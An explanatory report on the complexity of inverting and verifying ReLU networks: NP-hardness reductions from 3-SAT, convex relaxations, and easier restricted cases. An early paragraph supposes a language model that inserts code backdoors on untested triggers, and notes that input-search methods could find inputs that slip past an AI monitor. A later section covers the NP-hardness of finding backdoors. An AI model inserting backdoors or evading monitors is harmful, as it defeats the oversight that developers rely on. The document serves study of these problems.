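# The computational complexity of inverting neural networks and of their convex relaxations

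## What does it mean to invert or verify a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Running it forwards, from input to output, takes little computation because it consists mainly of repeated multiplication and addition. Inverting a network means finding an input that produces a given output. Verifying a network means proving that no input in some permitted range leads to a forbidden output. Both tasks are much harder than running the network, and computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory they need, makes that comparison precise. Practical tools often replace the network with a "convex relaxation", which is easier to solve and gives bounds on what the network can do, but not the exact answer.

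The best-known use of verification is certifying robustness, which means trying to prove that changing a few pixels never changes the label a classifier gives an image. This property can be stated mathematically. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can do the same for recognising a cat, so nobody can prove that a classifier does it correctly. Some safety requirements can also be stated precisely. For example, a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions should tell the aircraft to turn right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

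People who work with image generators need the inverse itself. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. A damaged photograph can be restored by searching for a code whose picture matches the surviving pixels. Inversion is also a threat when the input is private. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) treats resistance to inversion as a security property that a developer might want to certify.

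AI safety researchers face a version of this problem. Suppose a language model writes sound code in every situation its developers test, but would insert a backdoor in some related situation that they have not thought of. Running the model on the triggering text would immediately confirm the problem, but finding that text is hard. A method for finding it could also find inputs on which an AI monitor fails to flag an attack. Most models probably produce bad output on some sufficiently contrived text, so asking whether a bad input exists is informative only if we restrict which inputs count. Language models also read discrete text and contain more than the simple units described below, so theorems about those units do not automatically apply to them.

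### A network small enough to compute by hand

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as a stack of layers. Each layer has a weight matrix $A$, a bias vector $b$ and an activation function $f$, and it turns its input $x$ into $f(Ax+b)$, which becomes the next layer's input. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers (all those before the last) use the rectified linear unit $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer here applies no activation.

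Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+2h_2.$$

For the input $(0.9,\,0.8)$, the two weighted sums are $0.7$ and $-0.7$. The first unit outputs $0.7$, the second outputs $0$, and $y=0.7$. For $(0.2,\,0.3)$, the sums are $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so the units output $0$ and $0.5$, and $y=1$.

The first input switches unit one on and unit two off, and the second input does the reverse. An activation pattern is a list of which units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every $\max$ disappears and the network is a linear function. It computes $y=x_1+x_2-1$ under the first pattern and $y=2-2x_1-2x_2$ under the second. A network with $k$ hidden units has at most $2^k$ patterns. The two units here can never both be on, because their sums always have opposite signs, but in a larger network it is rarely this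 easy to tell which patterns occur. Bollig gives a network with three hidden units that computes the larger of its two inputs, then changes the weights and remarks that it is now less clear what the network computes. Trained networks are similarly hard to interpret, and they have millions of weights.

### Four problems that are nearly one

$N$ denotes the network and $X$ the set of permitted inputs, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. In the last column, $N$ is the small network above, and both inputs range from 0 to 1.

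| Problem | Given, besides $N$ and $X$ | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | a target output $y^*$ | decide whether some $x\in X$ has $N(x)=y^*$, and find one | $y^*=0.5$: yes, $(1,\,0.5)$ |
| Reachability | an output set $Y$, described by linear inequalities | decide whether some $x\in X$ has $N(x)\in Y$ | $1.5\le y\le 1.8$: yes, $(0.1,\,0.1)$ |
| Verification | a safe set $S$, described by linear inequalities | decide whether every $x\in X$ has $N(x)\in S$ | $y\le 2.5$: yes |
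| Maximisation | weights $c$ on the outputs | find the largest value of $c\cdot N(x)$ over $X$ | $2$, at $(0,0)$ |

Inversion is reachability with a single point as the output set. Conversely, we can reduce reachability to inversion by adding one layer to the network. Suppose $Y$ consists of the outputs that satisfy the inequalities $a_i\cdot y\le b_i$. For each inequality, we append a unit $\max(0,\;a_i\cdot N(x)-b_i)$, which measures how much the output violates it. The sum of these units, $v(x)$, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $N(x)$ lies in $Y$. Solving reachability for the original network therefore amounts to inverting the new one with target 0.

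Verification is the complement of reachability, because a network is safe if no permitted input reaches an unsafe output. Both can be written as maximisation problems. If we build $v$ from the inequalities that describe the safe set, the property holds exactly when the maximum of $v$ over the box is zero. Similarly, if we build $v$ from the inequalities that describe $Y$, some input reaches $Y$ exactly when the maximum of $-v$ is zero.

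In the other direction, the maximisation problem can be solved by a series of reachability questions, each asking whether the output can be at least some value, such as 1 or 1.5. Each answer halves the interval in which the maximum must lie. With rational weights and a rational box, the maximum is a fraction of limited length, so a moderate number of questions determine it exactly. A procedure that only answers yes or no can also be used to find an input. One first asks whether a solution remains when the first hidden unit is required to be on. If not, the unit has to be off. Fixing that choice and repeating the test for each remaining unit gives the whole activation pattern, and the input is then found by solving a system of linear inequalities.

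Robustness has the same form. In Bollig's version, every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input must have the same label as that input, where the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. For a single image with label $c$, this means checking that output $c$ stays larger than every other output throughout a small region around the image.

### Proofs that an input exists, and proofs that none does

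In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For a network, the description includes every digit of every weight. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use the example of Sudoku, where completing the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

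"Some input produces this output" is a statement of that kind. The natural certificate is the input itself, but its coordinates are real numbers, whose digits might never end. The usual solution, as Wurm describes it, is to supply the activation pattern instead. Under a fixed pattern, "this unit is on" and "the output equals the target" are linear conditions on the input. Checking whether some input meets all of them is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. For the target $0.5$ in the small network, the pattern "first on, second off" reduces the conditions to $x_1+x_2=1.5$, which some inputs in the box satisfy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) instead uses the input itself as the certificate, written as a fraction of polynomial length, and evaluates the network exactly. This works because a solvable linear program always has a solution with reasonably short coordinates.

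The claim that no input produces a given output can be refuted by a single input that does. Showing that each activation pattern fails proves the claim, but the proof can have $2^k$ parts. Problems in which every "no" has a short certificate form the class coNP. Verification is in coNP because a single bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe. Nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every safe network.

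A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer, like the extra layer that turned reachability into inversion. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A, up to the time the translation takes. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The coNP versions of both terms work the same way. Bollig proves that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete by a reduction from logic, and that deciding whether no such input exists is coNP-complete. If every unit just passes on its weighted sum, the problem is a single linear program and lies in P, so the hardness comes from the units switching on and off.

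These statements concern the worst case. An NP-hard problem may have many easy instances, and we cannot tell from NP-hardness alone whether the networks people train are among them.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses "verification" for the question of whether some input satisfies an output constraint, and so finds it NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* does the same. This report calls that question reachability and uses "verification" for its complement, which is coNP-complete. The results agree despite the different terms.

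Some network problems are not known to be in NP but belong to a class that contains it, the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This class consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Such network problems tend to arise when unknowns multiply one another, for example when the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs.

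### What "hard" assumes

If P equalled NP, these hardness results would not rule out efficient algorithms, since every NP-complete and coNP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but as of late November 2026 nobody had published a proof. A proof appeared that month of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explained why this does not settle the original question, which he considers still "far out of reach for man or machine". But Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, feels "in my bones" that a proof is not far, according to a blog post quoted by Basu and Sabin.

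Many older papers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, needs time whose exponent grows at least in proportion to the number of variables, $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis have therefore lost their basis, but 3-SAT has not become easy. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which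 covers anything a computer could store.

An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it does not necessarily take exponential time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from NP-completeness that an exact verifier must use a search that is exponential in the worst case. The searches in current use are exponential in the worst case, but NP-completeness does not imply that every possible search is.

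### Bounds in place of answers

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convex optimisation means minimising a bowl-shaped function, or maximising a dome-shaped one, over a convex set. Linear functions count as both. Convexity is useful because any solution that no small step can improve is the best over the whole set. The small network lacks this property. At the corner $(1,1)$ its output is 1 and every small step inside the box lowers it, but the maximum is 2, at the opposite corner.

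A convex relaxation replaces the set of all combinations of input, hidden values and output that can occur in the network with a larger convex set. In the example, each weighted sum lies between $-1$ and $1$ on the box, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. A crude relaxation keeps these limits but ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. Both units can then be 1 at once, so the relaxation's largest output is $1+2=3$. This is a valid upper bound on the real network's output, although the network never reaches it.

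The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxation's bound and the true optimum, here $3-2=1$. A relaxation with no gap is exact. When maximising an output over a box, the smallest convex set that contains every true behaviour always gives an exact relaxation. But a usable description of that set would let us solve the original problem, so finding one is in general no easier than solving that problem. Useful relaxations are a compromise between a small gap and a short description.

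A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. Verifiers built on relaxations are sound because the relaxed set contains every output the network can produce. With the bound of 3, such a verifier correctly certifies that the output stays below 3.5. It can also prove that some inversion problems have no solution. For example, a target of 4 lies outside the relaxed set, so it has no preimage in the box. Short proofs that no input exists are not available in general, and a relaxation provides one only when its bound is tight enough to exclude the target.

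A verifier is complete if it always reaches a decision. A verifier that uses the crude relaxation is incomplete because it can only prove that the output is at most 3. When asked whether the output can exceed 2.5, it has to report "unknown", even though the output never does. Albarghouthi divides verification methods into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every network, because the verification problem is coNP-complete.

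## Why is exact inversion NP-hard?

The proof encodes a logic problem, usually 3-SAT, in the weights of a network, so that finding the right input also solves the logic problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes at least one literal in every clause true. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a fast translation of every formula into an inversion problem proves that inversion is NP-hard.

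The main difficulty in the proof is that logical variables have two values, while a network accepts any real number. Unless the network prevents it, a solver can set every variable halfway between true and false and satisfy clauses that no true-or-false assignment satisfies. A short web essay, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, solves this problem with a single hidden layer. It asks whether a network has a backdoor, meaning that some input can push an output above a threshold, but the same construction also proves that inversion is hard.

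### Forcing each input to be +1 or −1

Write $\sigma(z)$ for $\max(0,z)$, and let $+1$ stand for true and $-1$ for false. Each input $x$ feeds four hidden units, which the output layer combines as

$$g(x)=\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)-2\sigma(x-1)-2\sigma(-x-1).$$

A small group of neurons like this, which imitates one part of a formula, is called a gadget. The first two terms add up to $|x|$. The third unit switches on when $x$ exceeds 1 and the fourth when $x$ drops below $-1$, and each then subtracts twice the excess. So $g(x)=|x|$ between $-1$ and $1$, and $g(x)=2-|x|$ outside. The graph looks like the letter M, with two peaks of height 1. The gadget outputs 1 only when $x$ is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and less everywhere else. (A convex relaxation cannot preserve the M, because the average of its two peaks lies above the dip at zero.)

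The outer slopes stop one input from compensating for another. With $|x|$ alone, the input $(3,0,0)$ would score 3, the same as $(1,1,1)$.

### Penalising a false clause

The construction adds one hidden unit for each clause. In the signed sum $s\cdot x$ of the clause's three variables, a variable has sign $-1$ if it appears unnegated and $+1$ if it appears negated. When the inputs are $\pm1$, a false literal contributes $+1$ and a true literal contributes $-1$. The sum is therefore 3 if all three literals are false and at most 1 otherwise, so the unit $\sigma(s\cdot x-2)$ outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The output layer subtracts this value. For the clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", the unit is $\sigma(-x_1-x_2+x_3-2)$.

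For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the whole network is

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma(s_j\cdot x-2).$$

The network has $4n+m$ hidden units, and every weight and bias is an integer between $-2$ and $2$, so writing it down takes little longer than reading the formula.

The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input gives $F(x)=n$. Given a satisfying assignment encoded as $\pm1$ values, every gadget outputs 1 and every clause unit outputs 0, for a total of $n$. Conversely, suppose $F(x)=n$. No gadget can exceed 1 and no clause unit can be negative, so every gadget must equal 1 and every clause unit must equal 0. The first condition means that every input is $\pm1$, and the second means that every clause has a true literal.

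By the same bounds, $F$ never exceeds $n$. The essay's question of whether the output can be at least $n$ is therefore the same as whether it can equal $n$, which is an inversion problem with a single number as its target.

For example, a formula might have three variables and the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The clause units are then $\sigma(-x_1-x_2-x_3-2)$ and $\sigma(x_1+x_2-x_3-2)$, and the target is 3.

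| Input | Sum of the three gadgets | First clause unit | Second clause unit | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $(-1,-1,-1)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $(1,1,-1)$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(3,0,0)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The first row is a satisfying assignment. The next two rows each make one clause false, which lowers the score by 1. The origin scores 0 because its inputs are neither true nor false, even though it violates no clause. Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, so the target 3 has exactly six preimages, all isolated points.

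Accepting an output slightly below the target does not make the problem easier. Suppose each clause uses three different variables. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $F$ never rises above $n-1$. Let $T$ be the sum of the distances from each $x_i$ to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, so that the gadgets add up to $n-T$. If each variable is assigned true or false by its sign, some clause has three false literals, because the formula is unsatisfiable. For that clause $s\cdot x$ is at least $3-T$, so its unit subtracts at least $1-T$. The output is therefore at most $n-1$ if $T\le 1$, and less than $n-1$ if $T>1$. Proving that the output always stays below $n-\tfrac12$ thus amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable, so verification is coNP-hard.

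According to the essay, hardness for one-hidden-layer networks carries over to every kind of model that contains them. This is true if the rest of the model can pass arbitrary inputs to the network. In a language model, the network receives only vectors that earlier layers compute from text, so the claim needs an additional argument.

### Why the problem is in NP

Inversion is also in NP, with the activation pattern as the certificate for a "yes". The cleanest proof is by Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Let $z_k$ be the weighted sum that enters unit $k$ and $h_k$ the unit's output. Given the pattern, the checker writes down

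$$z_k\ge 0,\;\; h_k=z_k\quad\text{if unit } k \text{ is on},\qquad\qquad z_k\le 0,\;\; h_k=0\quad\text{if it is off},$$

together with the limits on the input and the requirement on the output. Every condition is linear in the unknown inputs and hidden values, and the number of conditions grows in proportion to the size of the network. A linear-programming algorithm decides in polynomial time whether they have a common solution.

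Any solution of this linear program describes an actual computation of the network, because the conditions force each $h_k$ to equal $\max(0,z_k)$. Conversely, if an input reaches the target, its pattern of on and off units is a valid certificate. When $z_k=0$, both choices give $h_k=0$, so the check needs no strict inequalities, which linear programs do not allow.

The three-variable network has 14 hidden units. Consider the pattern in which the three units $\sigma(x_i)$ are on and the other eleven are off. The conditions simplify to $0\le x_i\le 1$, the two clause inequalities and $x_1+x_2+x_3=3$, and the only solution is $(1,1,1)$. Now switch on the three units $\sigma(-x_i)$ and the first clause unit instead. The output becomes

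$$(-x_1-x_2-x_3)-(-x_1-x_2-x_3-2)=2,$$

which is constant, so this pattern can never give 3.

Sälzer and Lange also conclude that reachability takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, since an algorithm can then try every pattern. Trying every pattern is impractical for the prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which have 300 units each and so about $2\times10^{90}$ possible patterns.

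### What was wrong with the first proofs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and gave a proof that the problem the verifier solves is NP-complete. The claim is true, but Sälzer and Lange found a mistake in each half of the proof.

The hardness half also starts from 3-SAT, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Negation is $1-x$, and a clause with literals $q_1,q_2,q_3$ becomes $1-\sigma(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$, which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clause values, and the total has to equal the number of clauses. All of this works for inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. To keep real inputs near those values, Katz and colleagues gave each one an extra output,

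$$\sigma(\varepsilon-x)+\sigma(x-1+\varepsilon),$$

for a very small $\varepsilon$, and required it to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They believed that only inputs within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 would pass. But at $x=\tfrac12$ both units are off and the gadget outputs 0, which is allowed. In fact every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes.

This breaks the reduction. When every variable is $\tfrac12$, every literal, negated or not, is also $\tfrac12$. The three literals of any clause then add up to 1.5, and the clause value is 1. The network therefore reaches its target for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

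Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

$$\sigma\!\left(\tfrac12-x\right)+\sigma\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12=\left|x-\tfrac12\right|-\tfrac12$$

and required it to equal 0, which happens only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Every output then has a single required value, so the repaired proof also covers inversion. Bollig uses this version in his lecture notes. There is a smaller fix as well: keep the original gadget but raise the lower limit on its output from 0 to $\varepsilon/2$, which excludes the middle of the interval. Katz and colleagues repaired their gadget along these lines in an extended version of the paper.

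To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate. Their procedure guesses an input, runs the network and checks the output. The check is fast relative to the length of the input, but they gave no reason why a short input should exist. The extended version of their paper did not correct this.

In 2021 Sälzer and Lange knew of no argument for the missing bound, and they avoided the problem by guessing the activation pattern. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they noticed that their own proof supplies the bound, because a solvable linear program always has a short solution, so the original certificate was valid. The paper also extends membership in NP to every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, by guessing which piece each unit uses.

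Another early proof, by Ruan and colleagues, failed for a related reason. It used the sign function and treated every negative number as "false". But two negative inputs can behave differently once the network adds a number to them. For example, adding 2 to $-3$ and $-1$ gives $-1$ and $1$, which have different signs. The network could therefore reach its target on real inputs that correspond to no satisfying assignment.

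### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange also gave a version of their construction with one hidden layer and one output. They limit each input to the interval from 0 to 1, sum the terms $|x_i-\tfrac12|$, subtract 1 for each false clause and ask whether the network can output $n/2$. This takes $2n+m$ hidden units. The essay's gadget needs two more per variable because its inputs are unbounded and it has to enforce the limits itself. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) credits Froese and colleagues with a related result, that deciding whether a three-layer network can output a nonzero value is NP-hard.

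Reachability stays NP-hard even without the artificial mixture of weights used in these networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks whose weights and biases each equal zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, for any choice of the two numbers. The problem also stays hard when no unit has more than two incoming connections. The networks in these proofs have more than one hidden layer. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm works for all networks that meet such restrictions, but the networks in the proofs still encode formulas and were not trained on data.

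Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) study image generators in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* and prove two hardness theorems. The first is about a two-layer network (one hidden layer and an output layer) whose latent code may contain only $+1$ and $-1$. Because the problem already restricts the inputs to these values, the network needs only the clause units $\sigma(s\cdot x-2)$. It outputs their sum, which counts the false clauses. Deciding whether some code makes this output 0 is NP-complete.

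The second theorem allows real inputs and uses a network with four layers and two outputs. The first two layers clamp each input to the interval from $-1$ to $1$. A ReLU layer cannot output a negative number, so the network represents each clamped value $v_i$ by its positive part and its negative part. The third layer contains the clause units and two units that sum the positive parts and the negative parts separately. The fourth layer outputs the sum of the clause units and the sum of all the $|v_i|$. With $k$ inputs, the target is the pair $(0,k)$. The second output equals $k$ only if every $v_i$ is $\pm1$, and the first output is then 0 only if every clause is true.

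The essay's construction does the same with two layers, because it subtracts the penalties from the score and so needs only one output. Two layers is the minimum, since Lei and colleagues show that a single ReLU layer is easy to invert when all its outputs are visible. A positive output means the unit is on and gives an equation, while a zero means it is off and gives an inequality. The target therefore determines the activation pattern, and one linear program can then invert the layer. A second layer hides the pattern by adding the units' outputs together.

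It also breaks up the set of solutions. For one layer that set is convex. Lei and colleagues give a two-layer example in which it is not:

$$G(z)=\sigma\big(\sigma(z_1+2z_2)-\sigma(3z_1+z_2)\big).$$

The inputs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both give 1, but their midpoint $(0,2)$ gives 2.

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that three hidden ReLU units are enough for NP-hardness when each input must be 0 or 1. The reduction starts from PARTITION, the problem of dividing a list of numbers $r_1,\dots,r_N$ into two groups with equal sums. Let $W$ be the total, and let $x_i=1$ mean that $r_i$ goes into the first group. Two units compute the imbalance $\left|\sum r_i x_i-W/2\right|$, and a third adds a small positive amount that any nonzero imbalance cancels. The output can therefore be positive exactly when an equal division exists.

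If the inputs can be fractions, this construction does not prove hardness, because setting every $x_i$ to $\tfrac12$ balances any list. This is consistent with Sälzer and Lange's polynomial-time algorithm for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units. With real inputs, networks that are hard to invert need a growing number of units, and the reductions from 3-SAT use several units per variable to make the inputs behave like truth values.

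### Hardness when an input is known to exist

For privacy, the question is whether a model's output identifies the input that produced it. An attacker who sees the output already knows that such an input exists. Wurm turns this into a decision problem: given a set of permitted inputs, a region of outputs and a tolerance $\delta$, do all permitted inputs whose outputs fall in the region lie within $\delta$ of one another? If they do, anyone who finds one of them knows the private input to within $\delta$. A network resists inversion if the answer is "no" for small $\delta$.

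Wurm proves that this problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Two inputs that reach the output region and are far apart are a short proof of "no". To prove hardness, he starts from the problem of whether any input $x$ reaches the region, and adds a coordinate that the network ignores. If some $x$ reaches the region, so do $(x,0)$ and $(x,1)$, which are at least 1 apart, so the answer is "no". If no $x$ does, there are no inputs to compare and the answer is "yes". The hard "yes" cases in this proof therefore have no private input to protect. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still hard when some input is known to reach the region.

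For any $\delta$ below 2, deciding whether the output identifies the input is coNP-hard, even for someone who already has one input that produces it. The proof uses the M-shaped gadget and starts from any 3-SAT formula with variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$. It adds a variable $t$ and a clause "$t$ or not $x_i$" for each $x_i$, and extends each original clause with "or not $t$". If $t$ is false, the new clauses force every $x_i$ to be false, and this assignment always satisfies the new formula. If $t$ is true, the original formula has to be satisfied. To handle clauses with $q$ literals instead of three, the clause unit's bias becomes $-(q-1)$. With target $n+1$, the resulting network always has the preimage $(-1,\dots,-1)$. It has another exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, and any other preimage differs from the first by 2 in the coordinate $t$.

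## Which restrictions make the problem easier, and which variants are harder?

Inverting ReLU networks is hard in general, but some restricted cases are easier. Limiting the number of layers or their width alone helps only in extreme cases. Limiting both the number of inputs and the number of layers gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but its exponent grows with both limits.

### One hidden layer

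Lei and colleagues showed that one linear program inverts a single ReLU layer whose outputs are all visible. It is harder to tell whether a layer ever gives two inputs the same output. The layer with outputs $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ never does, but without the second unit, every negative input would give 0. An active unit's output equals its weighted sum, while an inactive unit's output shows only that its sum is not positive. The layer therefore separates all inputs only if the active units' weight vectors determine $x$ in every region where the same units are active. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that checking whether a layer separates all inputs is coNP-complete, even if each unit takes at most two inputs. A developer therefore cannot easily check in advance whether the input an attacker recovers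 from a single layer is always the only match.

A single output that adds up the hidden units already makes reachability hard. The constructions in the previous section needed gadgets to force each input to be $+1$ or $-1$. Froese, Grillo and Skutella avoid them by starting from a graph problem, Positive Cut. Each edge of a graph has a positive or negative integer weight, and the question is whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

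$$\varphi(x)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\big(\sigma(x_i-x_j)+\sigma(x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|.$$

If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the weight of the corresponding split. For other inputs, a threshold rising from the smallest coordinate to the largest splits the vertices into those above it and those below. The edge $ij$ crosses the split while the threshold is between $x_i$ and $x_j$, a distance of $|x_i-x_j|$. The output is therefore a sum of split weights, each multiplied by the distance over which that split lasts, so it can be positive only if some split has positive weight.

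For example, with three vertices and weights $w_{12}=2$, $w_{23}=-1$ and $w_{13}=-3$, the input $(0,3,1)$ gives $6-2-3=1$. The split that isolates vertex 1 has weight $-1$ and applies over a distance of 1. The split that isolates vertex 2 has weight $1$ and applies over a distance of 2.

This network has no biases, so multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the network can output a positive number, it can output exactly 1, so inversion with target 1 is NP-hard. If it has a positive output anywhere, it also has positive outputs for inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese, Grillo and Skutella add biases to move the origin to any chosen point, which proves that verification is coNP-hard for every set of permitted inputs that contains a ball, however small. Shrinking the region around an image therefore does not make the worst case easier.

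A few questions are easier for networks with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether such a network outputs zero everywhere and whether its function is convex. Every kink in the function lies along a whole hyperplane, so an algorithm can group the units that share a hyperplane and check each group separately. Both questions are hard for networks with two hidden layers.

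### Deep networks with narrow layers

The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. A narrow, deep network is like a long computation with very little memory, since each layer can pass on only a few numbers. Reductions that use separate units for every logical variable don't apply to such networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* covers much of this missing case by studying whether the output can be zero in networks with one input between 0 and 1.

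| Width | Any input from 0 to 1 | Only inputs that encode truth values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | open | NP-complete |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 1, each layer computes a monotone function, so the whole network is monotone too. With $L$ hidden layers, its graph has at most $2L+2$ linear pieces. An algorithm can compute all of them and find where the output is zero.

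At width 4, the proof encodes a whole truth assignment in the single input. It writes the assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes $\tfrac14+\tfrac3{16}=\tfrac7{16}$. These digits leave gaps between valid inputs, and the network's reading of a digit can change gradually inside a gap. Binary digits would not work because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at $\tfrac12$, and ReLU networks compute continuous functions. Multiplying the input by 4 and subtracting the first digit brings the next digit to the front. The network reads the digits again for each clause and keeps the results in a second number, which ends at 0 only if every clause is true.

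Most real inputs do not encode any assignment. The network cannot round them to valid encodings, since a continuous function from an interval to a set of separate points is constant. It can only measure whether something is wrong, and for this the proof uses the function

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}4x-1 & \text{if } \tfrac14\le x<\tfrac12,\\ 4x-3 & \text{if } \tfrac34\le x\le 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

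$F$ removes a leading digit 1 or 3 and sends every other number to 1, where it stays. For example, $\tfrac7{16}$ goes to $\tfrac34$ and then to 0, but $\tfrac12$ goes to 1. After $n$ applications, only the $2^n$ valid encodings have reached 0. Repeating one small block $n$ times thus picks out exponentially many points. These points form one stage of a fractal, which explains the paper's title.

$F$ jumps at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, so the network replaces each jump with a steep slope of horizontal width $\varepsilon$. This creates some extra zeros, but each lies within $\varepsilon$ of an encoding with too few digits, and another block fills in the missing digits. The network outputs the number of unsatisfied clauses plus the value of the gadget. If the formula is satisfiable, some input gives 0, and otherwise every input gives at least $\tfrac12$. For a formula with $n$ variables and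 $m$ clauses, $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $4^{-(m^2+2mn)}$. It still has a description of polynomial length, so the reduction is valid, but it relies on exact arithmetic.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* gives a different proof that the problem is NP-complete at width 4, by simulating a Turing machine with a four-input network. It also proves a similar result for smooth activations at width 6.

### Few inputs

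Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs. If we draw these lines one at a time, the $k$th line crosses the earlier ones in at most $k-1$ points, so it passes through at most $k$ regions and splits each in two. A hundred units therefore divide the plane into at most $1+(1+2+\dots+100)=5{,}051$ regions, so at most that many of the $2^{100}\approx 10^{30}$ conceivable activation patterns occur on regions of positive area. Solving one linear program per region decides any reachability question.

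With $d$ inputs and $n$ units, the number of regions is at most $\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nd$, which grows like $n^d$ for fixed $d$. The next hidden layer can cut each region again, so two hidden layers of 100 units on two inputs make at most $5{,}051^2$ regions, about 25.5 million. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and verifies an $\ell$-layer network in $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial factor. The running time is polynomial if $\ell$ and $d$ are fixed. The algorithm is little use for images, since with 100 inputs the bound for 100 units is $2^{100}$ again, or for the width-4 networks, which have one input but many layers. Froese and colleagues also find that a single input is enough for NP-hardness when depth is unlimited.

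An algorithm soon becomes impractical when the exponent on the input size grows with $d$. A fixed-parameter algorithm is better, because its running time is some function of $d$ times a fixed power of the input size. Froese, Grillo and Skutella give one for checking whether a single layer maps different inputs to different outputs. It searches for a region where the weight vectors of the active units do not determine the input. At each step it identifies at most $d+1$ units, at least one of which must be active in such a region, and tries each in turn. Each choice adds a linearly independent weight vector, so the search is at most $d$ levels deep and takes about $(d+1)^d$ steps, times a polynomial in the input size.

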